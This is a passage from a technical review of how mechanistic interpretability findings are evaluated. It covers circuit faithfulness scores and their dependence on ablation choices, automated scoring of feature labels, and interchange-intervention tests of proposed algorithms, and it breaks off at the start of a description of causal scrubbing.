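*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much the 87% depended on the details of the test. Researchers must choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what values to substitute, and at which token positions. They also choose whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The seven earlier studies reviewed in the paper each used a different combination of these choices.

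Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specified, the typical score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling ablation than with mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered them.

The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model favours the right name by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Taking the percentage on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. A circuit can therefore score 100% on average even if it matches the model poorly on every prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores varied widely between prompts,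 with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* more recently found the same sensitivity when it scored four circuits for the Mary-and-John task under three ablations. One circuit came from Edge Pruning, which learns during training which connections to keep. The last column gives the scores when each ablated component is replaced with a constant chosen to disturb the output as little as possible.

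| Circuit | F, mean ablation | F, resampling | F, learned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's circuit is the worst match to the model under mean ablation and the best under resampling. This is partly because the researchers used a resampling score to choose its size, though that is a normal way to choose a circuit.

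Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct ablation to settle such disagreements, because the ablation partly defines the task. In the Mary-and-John prompts, the next word is always a name. Replacing activations with their average over similar prompts preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which one. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also determine that the next word is a name. Both tasks are reasonable to explain, but they require different circuits.

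Tests on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs showed that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. Earlier researchers had found that three discovery methods did not fully recover the correct circuits. But the circuits those researchers treated as correct included connections needed only under zero ablation, while the methods used or approximated resampling. Once the ablations matched, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

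### Stricter tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relationship to the original's.
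- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two compiled programs and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. In the docstring task, the model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. In the years task, it completes a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" so that the second year is later than the first.

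| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem, because the equivalence test ignores the size of a difference. A circuit that was very slightly weaker than the model on every prompt would fail. The passes are also inconclusive. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no evidence of a problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

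Comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. The Mary-and-John and years circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, presumably because even a random circuit that large tends to lack something essential. Makou and colleagues likewise found that each of their 75 circuits beat 100 random ones of the same size. These circuits clearly contain parts that matter, even if they also contain parts they don't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the years circuit, and about 20% in the Mary-and-John circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

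With resampling ablation, removing either of these two circuits did more damage than removing the entire model, which is hard to interpret. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit's quality.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score that depends on the ablation might still help choose between two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. To check the scores, they counted how often each circuit gave the model's own answer, or a valid later year in the years task, on 100 new prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score gives fewer of these answers.

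The circuits came from four discovery methods, each run 30 times on the Mary-and-John, years and docstring tasks and an acronym task. Edge-SP, like Edge Pruning, learns which connections to keep.

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss when misranked | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
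| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The loss column applies to resampling. With 100 test prompts, a loss of one point is one prompt, so many of these pairs are nearly tied and might reverse with different prompts. Chance doesn't explain all the errors, though. Across the three ablations, KL divergence and two other faithfulness measures all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 comparisons, and in 144 of those the loss was at least five points.

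The yardstick also uses resampling, so the high rates under mean and zero ablation partly reflect disagreement between ablation methods. They don't show that resampling is the right method. The resampling column avoids this problem, but it still compares two different measurements. KL divergence covers all the output probabilities, while the yardstick depends only on the final answer, which a tiny change can flip when two answers are nearly tied.

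Geng and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to what they call context distortion. Parts of a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit can then score well because it happens to work with the replacements, even if another circuit is closer to what the intact model does.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both of two sets of prompts, with a loss of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the ablated connections and scored both circuits again. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration ranked the better circuit first on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically 17 connections.

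This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to misranking. It is weaker evidence that they are the main cause, because the search could try up to 50 sets of connections for each pair and needed only one to work. It would help to know how often the same search makes a correct ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a better score, since the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

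The rates were lower, at 2.5% to 16.2%, on InterpBench, a set of small models with known mechanisms.

### Correct answers and errors

Average scores barely reflect a model's mistakes when mistakes are rare. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*'s tests, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 Mary-and-John prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of these mistakes with almost no effect on its average score. The table shows how often the four circuits gave the same answer as the model under mean ablation.

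| Circuit | Model was correct | Model was wrong | Model was correct, similar margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% |

The last column controls for how close the model's choice was. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a circuit is more likely to disagree with the model on any near tie. The researchers therefore paired each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. This narrowed all four gaps in the table, most of all for EAP-IG, but they remained large.

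On multiple-choice science questions, the gap between a circuit's match rates on correct answers and on errors sometimes disappeared when the errors were compared with correct answers of similar margin. One circuit for Llama-3.1-8B, with 2% of the model's connections, matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins similar to those of the errors. The circuit generally did poorly when the model's margin was small, so its lower match rate on errors isn't evidence that the model makes them by a separate mechanism.

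For the Mary-and-John task, the errors that the published circuit fails to reproduce do seem to involve parts of the model that it leaves out. The researchers searched for attention heads at particular token positions that they could add to the circuit to reproduce more errors without losing correct answers. They chose 63 additions from 3,574 candidates and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. Agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. The larger circuit therefore reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers.

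Making any circuit larger tends to bring it closer to the model, but comparable random additions reached only 17% to 41%. Biasing the published circuit toward the wrong name, by enough to lose as many correct answers, reached 20.4%.

The additions also suggest how some of the errors arise. On "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly answers "Courtney". The added heads carry information about the object, here the bone, which affects how strongly the S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name. When the researchers replaced only this information with its value for "snack", the circuit switched to the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. Someone using the published circuit to explain why GPT-2 fails on such prompts would miss the object's influence.

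Finding such parts automatically is harder. Giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Circuits on variants of their task

Researchers usually score a circuit on new prompts of the same kind they used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the kind of prompt, for example by adding a third person to the Mary-and-John sentences or rewriting them in the passive. In GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found a separate circuit for each variant and tested each circuit on the other variants.

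In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit counted as failing if it scored below the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some failures were mild, but others were severe. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to say what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

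This box task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall count mostly reflects that task. All nine pairs from a copying task transferred in both directions, which fits Makou and colleagues' finding that copying circuits for different words share a mechanism. A change of wording does not always require a new circuit, although Wu and colleagues had found separate circuits for different sentence templates.

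A circuit can score high on faithfulness across varied data and still combine more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B for both. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, while circuits extracted separately for each task scored 0.92 and 0.60. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would have seen good scores and no sign that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

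### What a good score supports

Because no single score covers all these problems, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a software library, CircuitKIT, that reports six:

- Patching: how well the circuit works when the rest of the model is pushed toward its values on an altered prompt.
- Ablation: how well it works when zeros or averages replace the rest.
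- Stability: how similar the circuits are when discovery is repeated on new samples.
- Robustness: whether the patching score survives paraphrases, distracting sentences and swapped names.
- Baselines: whether the circuit beats random circuits of the same size and circuits chosen by the size of their weights.
- Generalisation: how well it works on a related task.

An optional seventh score measures whether circuit-guided changes to the model have consistent effects when the circuit is rediscovered. The tests would detect a circuit that works only on one wording or under one ablation. But none of the six core tests removes the circuit from the model or scores the model's errors separately, so a circuit could do well on all six and still miss a second path.

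The 26 heads in the published Mary-and-John circuit score 0.956. This shows only that they close about 96% of the average gap between the ablated model and the intact one when the MLPs keep running and all the other heads are set to their average values on similar prompts with unrelated names. To say that the model depends on these heads, a researcher also has to remove them and look for backups. To say how the heads do the task, the researcher needs evidence about the steps inside the circuit, because F depends only on the output.

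Researchers can get such evidence by predicting how the model will behave on untested inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. This test ablates nothing, so it avoids the problems with replacement values. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. The result also supports only the general idea that the model rules out a repeated name, and doesn't show which heads do it.

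## How feature labels are scored

People understand a circuit through the labels on its features, so a circuit that passes every ablation test can still mislead them if the labels are wrong. Language models now write most of these labels. One model, the explainer, receives the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another model, the scorer, receives the description and some texts without their activations, and predicts how the feature responds to each. The label gets a high score if the predictions match the recorded activations.

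*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares four common scores:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for useless ones.
- Detection: the scorer sorts whole texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Guessing gives 0.5.
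- Fuzzing: the scorer sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the label. It succeeds if it accepts the words that activate the feature and rejects the others. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the label. The label succeeds if the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that express it.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) also uses a score called clarity. A language model writes new texts from the label, and the label succeeds if these texts activate the feature more than ordinary texts do. In intervention-based scoring, researchers instead test the feature's effect by amplifying or ablating it while the model being studied is writing. The label succeeds if the output changes in the way the label describes. Many papers call this score "faithfulness", but it is unrelated to the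 faithfulness of a circuit.

### An over-broad label

Suppose a feature is active only on the phrase "rather than", and the explainer labels it "comparison". The label fits every example given to the explainer, but it also fits "taller than", "unlike" and "as good as", which don't activate the feature.

Suppose a feature activates only on "rather than" but its label is "comparisons", and that 100 of 1,000 passages contain a comparison, 10 of which contain "rather than". A scorer that relies on the label will pick out all 100. Recall is perfect because these include all 10 activating passages, but precision is only 0.10 because the other 90 don't activate the feature. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of passages that both fit the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either. AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a random activating passage above a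 random inactive one, counting ties as half.

The last column of the table shows the results if a researcher tests only the 10 activating passages and 10 random ones, assuming that one random passage contains a comparison.

| Score for "comparison" | All 1,000 passages | 10 activating, 10 random |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
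| Precision | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.91 |

On the full set, the label does poorly on four of the six scores. It does well on recall, which ignores inactive passages, and on AUC, because most inactive passages contain no comparison and the scorer gets those right. On the small sample, it does well on all six, because the sample has almost none of the passages on which the label is wrong.

Detection usually uses a small sample, so it can miss that a feature labeled "comparison" responds only to "rather than". Van der Ben and colleagues, for example, use the 10 most activating texts and 10 random ones, on which this label would score about 0.95. Fuzzing would probably miss the error too, since "rather than" fits the label and a randomly marked word usually doesn't. Simulation and purity would expose it only if the sample had enough other comparisons. Clarity would expose it easily, because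 a model asked to write comparisons would produce many sentences like "She is taller than her brother", which don't activate the feature. A researcher can fix detection by replacing the random texts with comparisons that lack "rather than". The scorer would then accept all 20 texts, and the label would score 0.5.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 measures penalize descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. They took correct labels for a set of inputs and either removed half of them at random, to imitate a narrow description, or added extra ones, to imitate a broad one. A usable measure's score should drop in both cases. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve passed. AUC failed, and so did sampling only top and random examples. They also note that showing people a feature's strongest examples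 and asking whether the label fits, perhaps the most common check, measures only recall. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a measure could still fail in other ways.

Clarity, by contrast, doesn't detect when a label is too narrow. If a feature is active on all pets and its label is "dog", every text written from the label will activate the feature, even though the label leaves out cats. Labels therefore need one test for being too broad and another for being too narrow.

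### Labels in a stricter language

Ordinary English makes the "rather than" mistake easy, because a word like "comparison" has no clear boundary. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the explainer write in a small formal language instead. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all the forms of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category of meaning. The explainer can combine these and restrict them to a context, such as politics. For the feature in the example, it would have to choose between the symbol "rather than" and the field "comparison", which make clearly different predictions.

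On features from GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, the structured labels scored about as well as English labels from two standard methods, and were much shorter than those from one of them (a median of 41 characters against 139). When the explainer was given different samples of the same feature's examples, it produced identical structured labels 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two English methods. This consistency is useful for spotting duplicate features, but a short formal label is more likely to repeat word for word whether or not it is correct.

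Boggust and colleagues also tested whether people understood the labels. They gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 features and asked for three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that wouldn't. Participants did as well or better with the structured labels than with the English ones on 9 of the 12 features. One feature was active on "expected to", and its English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation. A participant took this literally and offered as a near miss a sentence that mentioned the phrase "expected to" without expressing anticipation, but the sentence activated the feature strongly.

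The structured labels could also be too terse. "Field: musician" described a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would expect the feature to activate on "guitarist" too. The study is small, and Boggust and colleagues chose features for which both kinds of label were accurate, so it shows how well people use accurate labels but not how often labels are accurate.

### What activates a feature and what it does

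Most of these scores concern only the inputs that activate a feature, but in a circuit the feature's effect matters at least as much. The "rather than" feature might make verbs ending in "-ing" more likely, as in "rather than waiting". The label "the phrase 'rather than'" would then describe exactly when the feature is active, but not its effect. The label "say a verb ending in -ing" would describe the effect but score poorly on detection, because such verbs also appear in many texts that don't activate the feature.

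Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a feature in a transcoder for Gemma-2-2B that activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". After "shall be conducted on", for example, it helps produce "the basis of the results". An explainer given only the activating words would be unlikely to identify this effect.

Patel and colleagues therefore also show the explainer which output words a feature makes more or less likely. In their Dallas graph, one feature is active on words such as "in" and "from" and promotes the names of capitals, so the explainer labelled it "say capital city". The list of promoted words helps, but it can be noisy, and it describes only the feature's direct effect on the output. A feature in an early layer may act mainly through later features, and the list would miss that effect.

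Intervening on a feature is the natural way to test whether a label correctly describes the feature's effect, but a low score is hard to interpret. Golimblevskaia and colleagues got low intervention scores for transcoder features with every labelling method they tried. They attribute this to redundancy, since a transcoder feature contributes only part of one layer's output and other components may have the same effect. A low score could therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the feature has little effect by itself. They suggest intervening on groups of features instead.

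### How much the score depends on the procedure

Researchers use label scores to compare features and to argue that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another. Both uses assume that the score would be about the same if someone else ran the test. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this on SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, an open multilingual model from Switzerland. They changed one thing at a time:

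- the source of the texts (mixed web text, cleaned web text, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of example texts (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)
- the type of SAE (three types)

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The table shows how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores for Pythia-160M.

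| Score | Text source | Random draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

The results for Apertus-8B were broadly similar, except that wording accounted for 57% of the variation in fuzzing scores and SAE type for 15% of the variation in detection scores. If two papers use different texts, a difference between their scores may have nothing to do with their SAEs. The small share for SAE type doesn't prove that the scores miss real differences, because the three types may be about equally easy to label.

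Some of the variation between text sources is also legitimate, because a feature can respond to one thing in Wikipedia and another in computer code. But agreement was poor even between the two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less convincing.

To measure whether individual features keep their scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

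An intraclass correlation (ICC) near 1 means that the scores mostly reflect differences between features, and anything below 0.5 is treated as poor. On Pythia-160M, paraphrasing the label gave an ICC of 0.86 for simulation and 0.82 for detection, so these scores don't depend much on wording. Changing the random draw gave −0.02 for simulation and 0.18 for detection, both in the poor range.

The most striking case is feature 2208 in Pythia-160M, for which the explainer produced nearly the same label from all five draws. Three of the labels, as printed, are identical ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), but their simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Across all five draws, simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729, while the detection score was 0.650 every time. Since the label hardly changed, the variation must come from the scoring, so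 more consistent labels, such as the structured ones, would not have solved the problem.

The constant score of 0.650 makes detection look more reliable than it is. Each score is based on yes-or-no answers for 10 activating and 10 random texts, so it can change only in steps of 0.05, and 0.650 means 13 of the 20 answers were correct. Average detection scores in this experiment were between 0.61 and 0.63, so most features were within a step or two of one another. A feature's score can therefore stay the same without distinguishing it from other features, which is why detection's ICC is only 0.18. Fuzzing has a similar problem, with average scores between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing.

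The simulation results may also exaggerate the effect of chance. The average simulation score across all features was 0.522 in the third draw and −0.124 in the fifth for Pythia-160M, and 0.459 and −0.128 in the same draws for Apertus-8B. If sampling had been independent for each feature, chance differences would mostly have averaged out over the 239 Pythia features. The averages rise and fall together in both models, which suggests that something common to a whole draw changed, such as how the experiment assembled the scoring texts. Under the printed prompt, the scorer also gives one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as a prediction for each token, so each correlation may be calculated from only a few numbers.

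The ranking of features also changed between draws, which a shift common to all features can't explain. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. This matters for anyone who picks the most interpretable features for further study. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws and reporting how well the scores and rankings agree.

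The tests measured only whether scores are repeatable. A scoring method could produce repeatable results and still give the label "comparison" a high score for a feature that is active only on "rather than".

### Predicting well without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that a high score may not mean the scorer learned anything from the explanation, which is what the score is supposed to show. The paper studied explanations of text classifiers, such as one that predicts someone's profession from a short biography. A language model, called the simulator, reads an explanation of the classifier and then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts.

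The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. But simulators given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes with no information about the classifier. Presumably some texts mislead both models.

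Explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four simulators, and lowered them for Llama-3.1-8B. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor", yet both methods averaged 0.712.

Replacing the class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" stops the simulator from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that gave only the real name of each class. It scored higher than every actual method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier works.

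Explanations helped the simulators more when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, so these results don't show that the simulators ignored them. The results also don't carry over directly to feature labels, because a scorer with no label has no description of what to look for. In detection, though, a scorer that sees all the texts together might still use a shortcut. If ten of the texts are about algebra, it could group them by topic even with a poor label.

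Researchers can test for this by scoring the same texts with a label taken from another feature. Patel and colleagues ran a related control on groups of features. The scorer picked out the activating texts 54.7% of the time for random groups, compared with about 82% for real groups and 50% for guessing, so a shortcut probably contributed little there. Such controls take little extra work and are worth running, especially because partly random dictionaries have also received high label scores.

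### When models write and grade the labels

Sometimes the same model is both explainer and scorer, as GPT-4o mini was in the tests by Boggust and colleagues. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that relying on an explainer replaces one black box with another. The explainer and scorer might also share an unusual understanding of a word. If both took "comparison" to mean mainly "rather than", the label "comparison" would score well but mislead a human reader.

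The main reply is that the activations come from the model under study, and the scorer can't change them. If the feature is inactive on "taller than", the two models agreeing about the label won't make it active. But this protects against a bad label only if the test includes "taller than" and the explainer hasn't already seen the test texts.

Repeating the scoring with a different model helps to check whether the results depend on one model's quirks. Patel and colleagues repeated their scoring with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and got broadly the same ranking of methods. All three models could still share a bias, and testing labels with people remains the better way to find out whether people will understand them.

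Interventions provide evidence that doesn't depend on the scorer if researchers measure the result directly. Patel and colleagues did this in their suppression test on the capital-city questions, where they read the result from the model's output probabilities. Standard intervention scores are less independent, because a language model judges whether the altered text matches the label. Interventions also test only the feature's effect, so they can't replace tests of when the feature is active.

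Golimblevskaia and colleagues label some features without asking a language model to write the label. Their method, WeightLens, uses the weights of the model and its transcoder to predict which tokens should activate a feature. It then runs each token through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. This worked for 58.8% of the features they tested in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Its labels generally scored better on clarity than labels written by a language model, but worse on purity, probably because many features also depend on context. Although a language model still produced these scores, the token check measures the feature's activation directly.

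### Labelling whole attribution graphs

Patel and colleagues' automatic annotation of attribution graphs both labels and groups features. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the output words it promotes or suppresses. The model then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges groups and removes irrelevant ones. Unlike ADAG, it doesn't use attributions, and it isn't given the features' layers or their positions in the prompt.

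To score a group, a language model first writes a description of it from its members' labels. In the label test, a scorer must pick the one label out of ten that belongs to the group. In the text test, it must find the five texts out of ten that activate a feature in the group. The first three rows of the table come from 15 graphs that people had already annotated, and the last row comes from 20 graphs of addition problems.

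| Groups | Label test | Text test |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Automatic, addition problems | 87% | 70% |

The automatic groups' advantage over the human groups on the label test is weak evidence that they are better, because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing labels and the test checks whether the labels in a group are similar. People may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their role in the graph. On the text test, which uses real activations, the automatic and human groups do equally well.

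The addition problems show that groups of features can score well without explaining how the model adds. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 graphs for sums such as 114 + 405. Of the 1,885 groups, 65% had names for surface details, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% had names like "say a number". Only 12 groups, fewer than 1%, had names for a step in the arithmetic. The groups still scored well above chance on both tests, because a group of features for the digit 4, for example, is coherent and easy to recognise.

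Patel and colleagues conclude that the labels are too coarse to reveal the parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues found for addition. Those paths were in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma-2-2B may add differently, but labels like "plus sign" wouldn't reveal any other method of addition either. Five text examples are probably too few for features like these, since Ameisen and colleagues also mislabelled an addition feature when they had only text snippets to work from.

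Coarse labels also limit what automatic searches can find. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and reviewed ten by hand, of which two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model being studied continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water. The rating model found this graph because its groups had names related to rivers. It rated graphs using group names and descriptions of individual features, so it could easily miss an unusual way of adding if those mentioned only digits and a plus sign.

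## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal values

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter, and labels describe what those parts respond to or promote. A proposed algorithm needs its own test because it also specifies what value each part computes and what the next part does with it. For example, two researchers could agree on which neurons make up an XOR circuit and still disagree about whether the first neuron computes "A or B" or "A and not B".

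For the Dallas prompt, the proposed algorithm has two steps:

1. state = the state containing the city
2. answer = the capital of that state

A rival algorithm looks up the answer from the city in one step and gives the same outputs.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It treats both as sets of variables, each depending on earlier ones. A researcher can intervene on either by fixing one variable and letting everything after it run as usual. The network carries out the algorithm if intervening on a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as intervening on the corresponding part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

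τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to an intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of network parts, with no overlap between groups. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a small hand-built network that checks whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so the variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to the two neurons together and not to either one alone.

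### Interchange-intervention accuracy

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a specific prediction attached. The researcher runs the model on a base prompt but gives one part the value it had on a source prompt, and the algorithm predicts the answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the prediction is right:

IIA = (1/N) × Σ [M(b, Z ← Z(s)) = A(b, z ← z(s))]

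M is the model, A is the algorithm, b is the base prompt and s is the source prompt. Z is the part of the model that supposedly holds the algorithm's variable z. The term in square brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of swaps.

Suppose the base prompt is about Dallas and the source is the same sentence about Oakland. In the algorithm, z is "Texas" for the base and "California" for the source. Setting z to "California" and running the second step gives "Sacramento". If the model also answers "Sacramento" after the matching swap, the bracket is 1. If it answers "Austin" or "Los Angeles", the bracket is 0. If the algorithm correctly predicts the model's answer in 80 of 100 swaps, IIA is 0.80.

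Some swaps are weak tests because a wrong hypothesis predicts the same output as the proposed algorithm. With Houston as the source, the algorithm predicts "Austin", and so does the hypothesis that the swapped part does nothing. Even the Oakland swap can't rule out several wrong hypotheses about what the part holds. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the Dallas prompt with three different sources.

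| What the part holds | Capital of the state containing Oakland | Largest city in the state containing Oakland | Largest city in the Golden State |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
| The city in the prompt | Sacramento | Sacramento | No clear prediction |
| The finished answer | Sacramento | Los Angeles | Los Angeles |
| The whole prompt | Sacramento | Los Angeles | Los Angeles |

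All four hypotheses pass the standard swap. Changing the question in the source prompt rules out the last two, and using a source prompt that names no city helps separate the state from the city. A correct hypothesis can also fail a swap test, for instance if a shortcut from Dallas to Austin outweighs the swapped state.

An IIA of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score measures how closely the algorithm approximates it, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). In practice, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample of prompts, as Méloux and colleagues note, so a perfect score applies only to the kinds of swap in the sample.

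An average can also hide where the algorithm fails. Suppose the algorithm describes the model perfectly for eight cities out of ten, but every swap involving the other two fails. Then 56 of the 90 possible swaps succeed, for an IIA of 0.62. A model that follows the algorithm loosely for every city could get the same score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these cases by trying every pair of sampled inputs in both directions and grouping inputs whose swaps work both ways. In the example, the eight cities would form one group and the other two would fall outside it.

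### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers usually change a variable and predict the model's new answer. In causal scrubbing, they make every change that should leave the model's performance intact if the proposed algorithm is right. For example, if a group of features represents only the state, replacing its activation on the Dallas prompt with its activation on a Houston prompt should not affect performance, because both cities are in Texas.

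Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) applies this idea to a whole hypothesis at once:

1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the model's output.
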